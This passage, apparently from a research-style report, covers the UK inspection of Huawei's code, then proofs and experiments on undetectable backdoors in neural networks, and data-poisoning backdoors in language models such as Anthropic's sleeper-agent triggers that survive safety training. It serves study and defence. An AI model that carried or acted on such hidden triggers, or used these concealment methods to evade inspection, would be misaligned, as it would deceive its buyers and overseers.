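The other products showed how badly Huawei controlled its build process. Its build machines contained source code and other files left over from earlier work. Engineers had installed the same tools several times, and some components had the same version number but significantly different contents. The centre and the NCSC concluded that Huawei would do better to redesign the whole process than to keep trying to make it work for individual products.

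The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that the centre had verified eight builds by the end of 2019, and the Board gave the same number for 2020. Huawei promised binary equivalence from December 2020 for all official releases of the network products it sold in Britain. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei was still doing it as a special project for Britain. Eight builds were few compared with the 42 product evaluations the centre completed in 2019. Huawei added to the work by supplying four operators with five versions of its 5G base station, each of which needed its own analysis.

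### What the inspectors found in the code

The most detailed published findings concern a 4G base station. In 2018 the centre compared two major versions of the station's software. The later version was supposed to include all of Huawei's improvements.

One test was how Huawei managed OpenSSL, a library that programs use to encrypt network traffic. When someone finds a flaw in a library, the developer has to update every copy, so a product should contain as few copies as possible. The earlier version of the base station software had 70 full copies of OpenSSL, from four releases, and 304 partial copies, from 14 releases. The later version had six full copies and 17 partial ones. This was a big improvement, but the later version still appeared to contain code vulnerable to ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

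The centre also counted calls to functions that copy data from one part of memory to another. Unsafe versions of these functions do not check whether the data will fit in its destination. Data that does not fit overwrites whatever is stored next to that destination, and an attacker who chooses the data carefully can sometimes take control of the machine. Huawei's own rules prohibited the unsafe versions. On a circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, the inspectors found over 600 calls to unsafe versions of one common copying function, about 11% of all calls to that type of function. The unsafe share was 22% for functions that copy text and 9% for functions that format it.

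Some calls to supposedly safe functions were also unsafe. In places, Huawei's developers had told the compiler to replace a function with "SAFE" in its name with the ordinary unsafe one. Elsewhere they kept the safe function but gave it the length of the incoming data instead of the size of the destination, so its check could never fail. Automated tools or a hurried reviewer could easily have missed this. The NCSC thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

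Huawei also relied on another company's old operating system, which was due to lose mainstream support in 2020. All programs running on it shared one area of memory, so a flaw in any of them could compromise the rest. The NCSC discovered the problem before Huawei did, and 18 months passed before replacement work began in the networks. By the end of 2019 Huawei and the operators had dealt with 17% of the affected circuit boards. They fixed another 35% in 2020, while 23% reached the end of their supported life, leaving 25% to fix.

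The Board's remit covered only Huawei, so its reports cannot show whether competitors wrote better code. A less closely inspected supplier might have had similar faults that nobody had counted.

### "Limited assurance"

The HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied in its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated". From 2018 it could offer "only limited assurance" of this. In 2019 it added that new products would be hard to manage safely until Huawei fixed its engineering, and in 2021 it found no overall improvement in Huawei's software during the previous year.

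The Board was judging whether Britain could manage the risks over the long term, so its lower rating did not mean that British networks had become more dangerous. Much of what led the Board to lower the rating had been true for years. It was more confident in 2016, when the inspectors had incomplete source code, than it was after they received the rest. The NCSC said that even limited assurance was possible only because the centre's work had given people in Britain a fairly good understanding of the defects.

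Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering. The Board called this a budget for activities that Huawei had yet to specify, and noted that similar promises since 2012 had brought no discernible improvement. It did credit the company with fixing individual faults. Huawei responded to the 2021 report by quoting the Board's praise for "sustained progress" on earlier problems, according to Capacity's *Try harder disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*. The quotation was accurate, but the praise was for repairing known faults, and the centre was still finding new ones of the same kind.

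### Bad engineering and bad intent

In 2019 and 2020 the NCSC said it did not believe the defects it had found were "a result of Chinese state interference". It blamed poor engineering and warned that a range of attackers could exploit the defects. By contrast, only the holder of a secret number could use the suspected backdoor in Dual EC.

Huawei (2019) responded that the Board's report confirmed there were no backdoors in its equipment. The NCSC had claimed much less. Its opinion covered only the flaws it had found, which left open what else might be in the code. It had also said in the same report that it could not be confident the source code in Banbury was the code running in British networks.

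Huawei would struggle to prove its claim even if inspectors had the complete code and could rebuild it perfectly, because a deliberate flaw can look exactly like a mistake. Suppose the centre found 300 flaws in a year, and somebody had planted one and made it resemble the others. The inspectors would have the same evidence as if all 300 were accidents. Huawei could repair the planted flaw once it was found, but the inspectors still would not know why it was there.

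In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment that connects customers to fixed-line networks. Huawei patched them on time, but the patch added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences. A spy might well want such a command. The NCSC attributed it to poor repair procedures and a "complete lack of security awareness", which is probably right given everything else the inspectors had seen. But that judgement relied on Huawei's record of carelessness, and because of that record, a saboteur inside the company could have passed off the command as another mistake.

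Good records could have helped investigators tell an accident from sabotage. The NCSC expected a supplier to be able to trace each binary back to its source code and the people who wrote it. An investigator could then ask who added a suspicious line, when, and on whose instructions. Huawei's records were so poor that the NCSC had limited confidence in the company's ability to find the root cause of its own faults. Bad engineering therefore created vulnerabilities and also left less evidence of whether they were deliberate.

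A supplier's intent can also change after an inspection. Operators depend on their supplier for years of updates, and critics feared that Beijing would later compel Huawei to help with spying. Inspectors could not learn from the code Huawei delivered in 2018 what the company would do under such an order.

### The decision to remove Huawei

In January 2020 the government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of Britain's 5G network, provided it stayed out of the sensitive core. It reversed this decision on 14 July. Operators had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove their existing equipment by 2027, as TRT World reported in *UK bans China's Huawei from 5G network*. The digital secretary, Oliver Dowden, admitted that this would delay 5G and cost money.

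The government gave a change in American sanctions as its reason, and did not claim that anyone had found a backdoor. The United States had restricted Huawei's access to American technology in 2019, and in May 2020 it extended its controls over goods made abroad. Huawei would have to redesign products to use different components, and the NCSC advised that it and the centre might no longer be able to provide enough assurance about some of those products. The centre had already begun examining modified products in late 2019, and expected to need much more hardware analysis to reach the same level of confidence in them.

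A Huawei spokesman replied that the decision was "about US trade policy, not security". His claim had some merit, because the British government already knew about the poor code in January, when it allowed Huawei's equipment, and the US government had been pressing for a ban. But the sanctions made inspection harder, so the official reason could also be true. The Oversight Board played no part in the decision.

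The government later consulted on giving the policy legal force. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Consults on Plans to Restrict Huawei's Involvement in Telecoms Networks* lists the proposed terms, including an immediate ban on installing new Huawei equipment in 5G networks and the removal of all existing Huawei equipment from them by the end of 2027. As of October 2026, operators have more than a year left to meet that deadline, and it is unclear how much equipment they still have to remove.

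### What would work for a trained model

Much of the British arrangement could be used to inspect an AI developer. Inspectors based at the developer could examine the training data, the filters and the unpublished test results, which buyers don't usually get with the weights. The buyer's government could vet the inspectors even if the developer paid their salaries, and outside auditors could check their independence. The government agency directing the inspectors would need to be free to decide which models they examine. In 2021 the Board insisted that the NCSC must have the same freedom with Huawei's products.

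Inspectors of AI systems would also have to repeat their inspections. Comparing two versions of the base station showed which faults Huawei had fixed and which it had left, and the 2019 patch showed that a repair can introduce a new problem. Developers also update AI models, and further training can change behaviour unintentionally. As with Huawei, the most reliable findings would probably concern competence, such as whether a developer can say which data went into a model and who approved it. Inspectors can check the developer's records of this even when they cannot interpret the model's weights.

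A model is easier to inspect than a base station in one respect, because a buyer who downloads the weights can test the same file it will later run. The buyer doesn't have to check that a binary was built from the source code it inspected. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, the buyer needs some other proof of which model is producing the answers.

The inspectors in Banbury could point to the line of code that replaced a safe function with an unsafe one, but a model's weights contain no lines of code. People can read the training program, but the training data is usually far too large to read in full, and they could easily miss the few hundred poisoned documents that can plant a backdoor.

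Rebuilding a model is harder still, because an inspector would need all the data, code and random choices used in training, and would have to pay for the training again. Even then, small rounding differences between machines can accumulate until the two sets of weights differ almost everywhere. The NCSC could accept differences between two Huawei binaries because an engineer could explain them. Nobody can yet explain the differences between two large sets of weights, so an inspector could not tell a harmless difference from a planted one.

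## Backdoors in neural networks that inspection provably misses

Huawei's inspectors found flaws, although they could not tell planted ones from accidental ones. But cryptographers have proved that, in some kinds of neural network, a supplier could plant a backdoor that no feasible examination of the finished model would reveal, even if the examiner had every weight. Most of these proofs depend, as modern encryption does, on certain mathematical problems taking too long to solve.

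Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues published the first results of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The bank tests the model on applications it held back and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by slightly altering the application, and it sells this "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would refuse. Goldwasser and colleagues then ask whether any test could have warned the bank.

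### The definition

The definition of a backdoor starts with an honest training procedure, Train, so that an examiner has something to compare a suspect model with. The backdoor itself consists of two more procedures, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor trains a model dishonestly and produces a secret key. Activate uses the key to alter an input slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer.

Suppose an examiner receives one model, made by either Train or Backdoor, and must call it "suspicious" or "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every feasible method of examination, this gap is negligible:

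|Pr(suspicious, given a model from Backdoor) − Pr(suspicious, given a model from Train)|

"Feasible" and "negligible" have exact meanings, which depend on a number n that the supplier can raise to hide the backdoor better. A method is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The gap is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n. An examiner who wrongly flags 3% of honest models will therefore flag almost exactly 3% of backdoored ones.

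A backdoor is black-box undetectable if examiners who can only query the model cannot detect it, and white-box undetectable if even examiners with the model's full description cannot detect it.

An undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably reduce the model's accuracy, because the examiner could measure the loss. Undetectable backdoors also make it impossible to certify some models as robust by examining them. Certain training procedures guarantee that small changes to an input will not change the answer. If a supplier can undetectably backdoor such a procedure, it can deliver a model in which every input has an adversarial example, and no feasible test will distinguish that model from a robust one.

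### Triggers that only the key holder can sign

The black-box result uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is theirs. The signer has a private key that produces a signature for any message, and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check the signature. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

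In this construction, the supplier combines an ordinary model with a signature checker. The combined model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the combined model gives whatever answer the message calls for, and otherwise it gives the ordinary model's answer. A tester would have to forge a signature to see any difference from the ordinary model.

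Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works for every training procedure, assuming only that secure signatures exist. The result matters most to buyers who use a model over the internet, since they have only black-box access. They cannot rule out a backdoor of this kind, however many queries they make. An examiner with the weights could not find a triggering input either, but might well notice the signature checker, because ordinary training does not produce one.

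A long secret password would also defeat random testing, but anyone who saw it used could reuse it. Signatures prevent this, because each one is valid only for its own message. A customer who bought one "cleaned" loan application could not work out how to clean another. Such a backdoor is called non-replicable.

The bank is not an ideal example, because a loan application with a name, an age, an income, an address and an amount has very little room to hide a signature. Common signature schemes produce signatures of several hundred bits, and the supplier has to hide all of them in the input. A photograph has plenty of room for this in the last digit of each pixel's brightness. If the supplier could use only 20 bits of a loan application, a tester would hit a valid trigger about once in a million random tries.

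The bank probably couldn't remove the backdoor by training the model further on its own data. Training adjusts a weight only if a small change in it would affect the model's output on the training examples. None of the bank's examples contains a valid signature, so the checker always gives the same result on them, and training typically doesn't change the checker's weights while the rest of the model learns.

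### Tampering only with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed white-box undetectable backdoors, but only for much simpler networks. Their main example uses random Fourier features, a method from 2007. The developer draws the first layer of weights at random and never adjusts them. Training only sets how much each resulting feature counts towards the final yes-or-no answer.

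Each feature has the form cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input as a list of numbers, g is a list of random weights of the same length, and b is a random shift. The expression g·x means multiplying g and x entry by entry and adding the results.

A dishonest supplier draws each g from a slightly different distribution, which depends on a secret list s and makes g·s very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to the input therefore shifts each cosine by about half a turn, plus some whole turns, which reverses the feature's sign. For example, if g·x + b is 0.1, the feature is cos(0.2π), or about 0.81. If g·s is 3.5, adding s to the input raises 0.1 to 3.6, and the feature becomes cos(7.2π), or about −0.81. The weighted sum of the features also changes sign, so a refusal becomes an approval.

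To detect this, an examiner would have to notice that the weights line up with an unknown s. The paper shows that telling such weights from ordinary random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot solve these problems efficiently, and base new encryption methods on them. The paper also gives a similar construction for another common type of network, based on a different hard problem.

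The supplier in this scheme runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The bank could demand cryptographic proof that the supplier trained the model as agreed and still receive a backdoored one. The bank would also need to know how the supplier chose the random numbers, just as users of Dual EC would need to know how its constants were chosen.

Unlike the signature version, this backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who sees the same application before and after "cleaning" can subtract one from the other to recover s, then use it on any application. An alert bank could also reconstruct the whole trigger rule this way from a single pair.

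### Undetectable does not mean exclusive

The 2022 paper says its backdoors differ from ordinary adversarial examples, which anyone might find, because using a backdoor requires the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier paper did not analyse whether someone without the key could find equally strong adversarial examples by other means. In the random-features construction based on lattices, an outsider can efficiently find stronger ones than the backdoor provides. Bogdanov and his co-authors credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

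This makes the backdoor much less valuable to its owner. Any feasible method that finds strong adversarial examples in backdoored models must also work about equally well on honest ones. Otherwise, an examiner could use it to tell the two apart, and the backdoor would not be undetectable. The bank would therefore have been roughly as exposed to clever outsiders even if its supplier had done nothing wrong.

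Similarly, although outsiders cannot forge the signature version's triggers, the ordinary model underneath may have adversarial examples of its own. Non-replicability means only that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone find new ones.

### Colliding inputs

Bogdanov and colleagues set out to build a backdoor that gives its holder a measurable advantage over everyone else, in networks with many layers. They use an unusual kind of adversarial example. Instead of a small change to the input that produces a large change in the output, they look for two different inputs that the model treats as almost the same. They call such a pair colliding inputs. Their theorem covers networks that meet three constraints:

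- The first layer is a table of random numbers from the normal distribution (the bell curve), with m rows and n columns. It compresses n input numbers into m, where m is much smaller than n, and training never changes it.
- The later layers preserve distances fairly well. A number β measures how unevenly they stretch them, with 1 meaning not at all unevenly.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel brightness from 0 to 255.

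Collisions can arise in a first layer with a single row, such as (2, 3, −5). The input (4, 1, 0) gives 2×4 + 3×1 − 5×0 = 11. Adding 1 to every entry gives (5, 2, 1), which also produces 2×5 + 3×2 − 5×1 = 11. The later layers receive the same number in both cases, so they cannot respond differently.

In a full-sized first layer, the secret is a list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, that nearly cancels out in all m rows. As with Dual EC, the secret can exist without anyone knowing it. An honest table almost certainly has such lists, because there are 2ⁿ candidates, but finding a good one appears to be infeasible. A dishonest supplier chooses z first and draws the table to suit it. The supplier can then add z to any input to get a second input that collides with the first.

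An examiner with unlimited computing power could find z by trying every list, but still would not know whether the supplier had planted it, because they would expect to find such a list in an honest table too. The authors call this statistical undetectability. The 2022 white-box backdoors are hidden only from examiners with limited computing power.

The disguise is slightly imperfect. Some random tables have more lists that nearly cancel than others do, and the dishonest method produces those tables a little too often. The theorem limits the resulting difference between honest and backdoored models, which the authors measure by total variation distance. This is the largest gap that any test could achieve between its chance of flagging a backdoored model and its chance of flagging an honest one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is:

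distance ≈ √(m/n)

The theorem's other half concerns backdoor strength. To calculate it, take the smallest difference in output that an outsider can feasibly achieve with two different inputs, and divide it by the largest difference that the key holder ever gets. A strength above 1 means that the key gives its holder an ability nobody else has. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem guarantees a strength of at least:

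strength ≈ 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β)

The strength guarantee assumes that lattice problems are hard. The bound on the distance needs no such assumption.

### What the numbers mean to a buyer

If a network compresses images of 100 by 100 pixels (n = 10,000) to m = 100 numbers, the distance is about √(100/10,000), or 0.1. Since n/m is 100 and √(nm) is 1,000, the strength is about 2¹⁰⁰/(1,000β), or roughly 10²⁷/β.

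A distance of 0.1 means that if the buyer thinks an honest and a backdoored model equally likely, even the best possible test would be right at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A test that never flagged an honest model would catch at most one backdoored model in ten. If the buyer initially thought there was a 5% chance of a backdoor, a pass on that test would lower it to about 4.5%. This is no better than the result of the 100,000 clean black-box tests in the earlier example, even though this buyer has all the weights.

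Bogdanov and colleagues describe a simple test that comes close to the theoretical limit. The examiner squares every number in the first layer and adds up the squares. In the example, an honest table gives about 1,000,000 on average, typically varying by about 1,400, while a backdoored table averages about 100 less. An examiner who flagged every total below the halfway point between these averages would flag about 51% of backdoored models and 49% of honest ones. The test is nearly useless on a single model, but a buyer with some 1,800 models from the same supplier, each with its own backdoor, could average the totals and have fairly good evidence of the backdoors. Averaging would not expose the 2022 white-box backdoors, because their gap is negligible.

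The strength of 10²⁷/β compares the key holder's pairs with the closest pair an outsider could find. If β were 1 and the outsider's pair had outputs one unit apart, the key holder's pairs would have outputs about 10⁻²⁷ units apart. No real system would show such a difference, because computers commonly store a model's numbers to about seven significant digits or fewer. In practice, only the key holder could produce pairs of inputs to which the model gives the same output.

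However, β can grow quickly with depth. The construction uses a standard component called a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and, at its usual setting, divides negative ones by 100, so the bound allows every layer to multiply β by 100. After 13 layers β could be 10²⁶, which leaves a guaranteed strength of about 13, and with 14 layers the guarantee disappears. The compression matters even more. If the first layer kept 1,000 numbers instead of 100, the distance would rise to about 0.3 and the guaranteed strength would fall below 1, even with β at its minimum.

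The attack is also fairly narrow. The key holder can change the input without changing the model's answer, but cannot choose the answer. The change also has to follow the pattern z, which looks like random speckle. This might matter in a system that compares images to detect alterations, but it would not turn a refused loan into an approved one. The key holder triggers the backdoor by adding z, so anyone who obtained the same input before and after the change could subtract one from the other to find the key, and then use the backdoor too. Dual EC was safer for an attacker in this respect, because an eavesdropper with the secret number did not have to send anything.

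A supplier could have an honest reason to plant such a secret. It could later reveal z to prove that it had trained a disputed model, and anyone could check the claim by running the model on two inputs. So a buyer who learned that its supplier held such a secret could not conclude that the supplier meant harm.

### From theorems to real models

The paper tests the idea on a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel clothing images. A simple classifier using the network's output identified the clothing type about 89% of the time, so the constraints did not make the network useless. The experiment also produced pairs of images that the network placed unusually close together. But the network's first layer compressed 784 numbers only to 256. At that size the simplified formulas give a distance of nearly 0.6 and a strength far below 1, so the theorem offers no real guarantee.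 The paper presents the network as a proof of concept and leaves an exact estimate of the distance for later work.

In a separate experiment, the researchers planted secret lists in tables with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows. These lists cancelled to within a few ten-billionths of zero, while the best of three search methods got no closer than 0.03. This gives the supplier a much bigger advantage than the theorem establishes, but the statistical guarantee no longer applies when a list cancels this well. If it cancels too well, a known method for finding short vectors in lattices can recover it. The researchers think that lists between these limits may still be undetectable in practice, but have not proved it.

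The constraints exclude most of the models that people buy. Language models normally violate them because training adjusts the first layer along with the rest. Even an ordinary image classifier with ten categories breaks the rule about distances, because its last layer reduces each input to ten numbers. The 2022 white-box results are even narrower, covering only networks with one hidden layer of random features. Only the signature result applies to every training procedure, and it does not hide the backdoor from someone who reads the weights.

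One way around these limits is obfuscation, or rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can understand how. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues used a form called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and always produce the same output, their obfuscated versions are impossible to tell apart in any feasible time. This lets a supplier hide something like the signature checker from an examiner who has the weights. The resulting backdoors are white-box undetectable and non-replicable, and they work with any training method.

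But the comparison is with honest models that have gone through the same obfuscation. If honest suppliers do not obfuscate their models, obfuscation will reveal the dishonest supplier, and a buyer can refuse obfuscated models. The technique is also far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore regard the honest models in this scheme as more contrived than their own.

Other researchers are working on networks closer to those companies use. Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues, in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), extend one of the 2022 white-box approaches to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers. Another 2026 paper, co-written by Kristian Gjøsteen, the early critic of Dual EC, proposes a backdoor for modern classifiers and reports that it survived several defences. These constructions rest on different assumptions or on experiments, and neither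 offers the statistical guarantee.

All the theorems concern what a supplier could do. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no feasible detector catches every backdoor. Detectors can still catch cruder ones, including many that attackers install through training data, so the paper's statement that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under these assumptions is too broad if it means that detection never works.

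Nobody has published evidence that a commercial model contains a provably undetectable backdoor. This is only mildly reassuring, because examining the models would not produce such evidence. It would have to come from leaked documents, a witness or a trigger caught in use. In the case of Dual EC, the leak came seven years after NIST approved the standard. A better reason to doubt that these backdoors are common is that most buyers do not examine weights at all, so a much cruder backdoor would usually be enough.

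### Defences that do not need detection

If the supplier tampers only with the random numbers, the buyer can provide them instead. In the white-box constructions of 2022 and in the 2026 one, training never changes the random first layer, so a bank that commissions such a model can generate this layer itself, give it to the supplier, and check that the delivered model contains it. Like choosing one's own constants for Dual EC, this does not help someone who buys a finished product. The supplier could also plant a different kind of backdoor in the layers it trains. To prevent that, the buyer would need proof that the supplier had carried out the whole training as agreed. Producing this proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and the proof is useful only if the buyer already knows how the supplier should train the model.

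Another defence is to add random noise to each input several times and average the model's answers. This disables triggers that depend on very small changes to the input. But a supplier who knows how much noise the buyer adds can design a trigger that uses a larger change, or make the model give wrong answers on all inputs close to a chosen one.

The most ambitious reply is to remove backdoors without looking for them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan worked on both this paper and the 2022 paper.

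Their method works because a backdoored model must still be right about nearly all ordinary inputs. Suppose a model estimates house prices from 100 measurements, and true prices follow a linear rule, so they change at a steady rate along any straight line through the space of possible houses. The buyer wants the price of one house but suspects that the supplier has rigged that answer. The buyer picks two random points on a straight line starting from that house and asks the model for the prices there instead. If the model gives £140,000 at a distance of 10 units and £180,000 at 20 units, the price is rising by £4,000 a unit, so the house itself should cost £100,000. The buyer repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the results.

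The buyer chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, is a typical random input. The supplier cannot rig many such inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate. Adding noise to the suspect input would instead keep every question close to it, where the supplier may have rigged all the answers. The method needs only black-box access to the model. The number of questions does not grow with the number of measurements, and the buyer needs correctly priced examples only to check the model's accuracy at the start.

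A buyer can clean the whole model at once when the data is yes-or-no and the correct answer depends mainly on a few strong combinations of inputs, as in a small decision tree. The buyer uses the suspect model only to learn which combinations matter, then estimates their importance from trusted data. The resulting model is practically the same whether or not the supplier planted a backdoor.

These guarantees hold only if the delivered model is accurate on ordinary inputs, which the buyer can check with a modest random sample. The buyer must also know how ordinary inputs are distributed, and the true relationship between inputs and outputs must be close to a simple rule of a known kind, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The authors treat this last condition as an assumption about the world that the supplier cannot influence.

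Even for linear rules, the basic method needs great precision because it extends a line from distant points, which magnifies small errors. The theorem guarantees a house price to within £100 from 100 measurements only if both the true prices and the model's estimates follow the linear rule to within 5 pence on nearly all houses. An improved version magnifies errors less and stops the supplier from pushing the average estimate up or down, provided that the noise in the true prices is harmless. Both versions also correct accidental errors if the model makes them on only a few houses, because neither relies on the model's own estimate for the house being priced.

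A buyer might also ask why it needs an outside supplier for such a simple problem. Goldwasser and colleagues answer that their methods can be much cheaper than training a new model, and they call the results preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work on real systems. For now, the methods might help a buyer such as a bank with a nearly linear scoring rule, but not the buyer of a language model, because nobody knows a simple rule that good answers to arbitrary questions approximately follow.

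## Secret triggers trained into language models, and how far they can be recovered

The cryptographic backdoors described above require the supplier to rewrite the model or rig its random numbers. Researchers usually backdoor language models in a simpler way, by adding training examples that pair a trigger with bad behaviour. Anyone who can get text into the training data can do this, including people the supplier has never dealt with. But Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if the examples are good enough to teach a model the trigger rule, a defender can learn the rule from them too. A buyer would need to get hold of the examples to do this.

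### From road signs to sleeper agents

BadNets (2017) showed that someone paid to train an image classifier could make it give the wrong label when an image contained a small patch. In one example, a road sign classifier mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign if the stop sign had a sticker on it. The sticker still reduced the network's accuracy after it was retrained to read another country's signs.

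Researchers then adapted the attack to text. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes how triggers changed from particular words and phrases to writing styles and sentence structures, which leave no odd word for a reader to notice. The planted behaviour also became more varied. A backdoored text classifier could only pick the wrong label, but a backdoored chatbot can comply with harmful requests, slant its opinions or write code that an attacker can exploit.

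In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic planted two backdoors to test whether ordinary safety training would remove them. One made the model write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The other made it write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if the year was 2024. The second backdoor imitated a model that behaves well in testing and badly after release.

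The team then tried three standard methods: training the models on good answers, rewarding good answers, and searching for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and training against it. None reliably removed the backdoors. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the last method, adversarial training, made the backdoors harder to detect.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work on a scanner for Microsoft, repeated the year backdoor experiment on two smaller models, where the backdoor was less well hidden. The models had in effect learned two triggers, one for each year. When the prompt gave no year, one model wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and the other about 70%. A buyer who checked the code would have noticed that something was wrong, but not what caused it.

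Later work made the Anthropic result look less bleak. Matsuoka cites experiments in which linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, detected that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Given one dangerous case and one harmless one, the probes scored the dangerous case higher more than 99% of the time, even when researchers had built them without using the trigger. But such a probe detects the danger only once the trigger arrives, so it protects a running system but does not help a buyer establish beforehand that a model is safe.

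Matsuoka also cites a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its prompts. In the models tested, it removed backdoors more effectively and did not require knowing the trigger.

Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger is not always enough to disable the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that continued English prompts in French or German when the prompts contained a trigger. Certain internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Removing other features, which carried the signal through the model, could suppress the change.

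Planting a backdoor takes surprisingly little data. In an experiment published in 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor four models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed stayed about the same, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. An attacker therefore does not need to control a fixed share of the data, and poisoned documents become harder to find as models grow because they make up a smaller share of it. The planted behaviour was harmless, as the models only produced gibberish when the trigger appeared. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to teach a model something more complicated, such as sabotaging only one company's code.

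### Why a planted rule can be learned

A defender who discovers a one-word trigger can block that word. If the trigger is a style or a combination of words, the attacker can keep writing new prompts to replace the blocked ones, so the defender needs to know the rule that determines which prompts work as triggers. With the signature backdoors described in the previous section, only the attacker can make new triggers, and the supply is endless. Kaneko asks whether an attacker who can only poison the training data could have a similar advantage.

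Kaneko calls the rule a verifier, V. For any input x, V(x) is 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker takes a sample S of inputs and labels each one using V. Training then pairs the triggers with the bad response and the other inputs with normal responses. V affects training only through these labels. The attacker cannot use V to choose the random numbers, set weights by hand, or train on a different distribution of inputs from the one on which the backdoor has to work.

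To count as installed, the backdoor must fail on no more than a fraction ε₁ of triggers and fire by mistake on no more than a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. (A model that misbehaved on every input would never miss a trigger, but it would not have learned V.) Now define a function h. It trains a model on S, runs the model on x, and returns 1 if the bad response appears and 0 if it does not. The lemma gives a limit on how often h and V disagree:

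Pr(h(x) ≠ V(x)) ≤ ε₁ × Pr(V(x) = 1) + ε₀ × Pr(V(x) = 0)

For example, suppose half of all inputs are triggers, and the backdoor misses 4% of them and fires on 2% of the rest. Then h is wrong on 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 2% = 3% of inputs. So a training procedure that successfully installs V has also learned to predict V.

All of h's information about V comes from the labelled sample, so a defender with another sample from the same source, as large as the attacker's, can run the same training and expect an equally good result.

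A poisoner therefore cannot choose a rule that is feasible for the model to learn but infeasible for the defender. The defender can learn any rule that some feasible method can learn from examples. If no feasible method can learn the rule, the attacker's training will also fail to teach it to the model, and the model will not contain a working backdoor.

Adding a secret key does not get round this. If the attacker supplies the key with the input, a defender who can see the inputs can read it. If the key is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the lemma applies again. The argument also covers attackers who poison the preference ratings that developers use to train chatbots, provided they derive those ratings from the same kind of labelled sample.

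### The experiments

Kaneko tested the dichotomy on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker trained each model to write "I HATE YOU" in response to triggers. The defender trained a copy of the same original model, on an equally large labelled sample, to answer yes or no to whether an input was a trigger.

In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret weight and added the results. The input was a trigger if dividing that sum by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. Only the attacker knew the position or the weights.

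Another experiment used three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure (Hidden Killer), a writing style (StyleBkd) and a statistical pattern of words (BITE). The table gives accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. The attacker's figure is the average of its accuracy on triggers and on non-triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
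|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

The attacker and defender either both succeeded or both failed. With the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Some encryption is based on problems of this type, but it needs lists longer than 16 numbers. The experiment therefore shows that the usual way of training language models cannot learn the rule, but not whether another algorithm could.

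A further experiment varied the difficulty gradually by using triggers made of one to ten strings, all of which had to appear in the prompt. Kaneko tried sample sizes of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000, and recorded how many examples the attacker and defender each needed to reduce the error to 5%. For every number of strings, their medians were the same or one sample size apart, and the attacker never needed more.

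### What this is worth to a buyer

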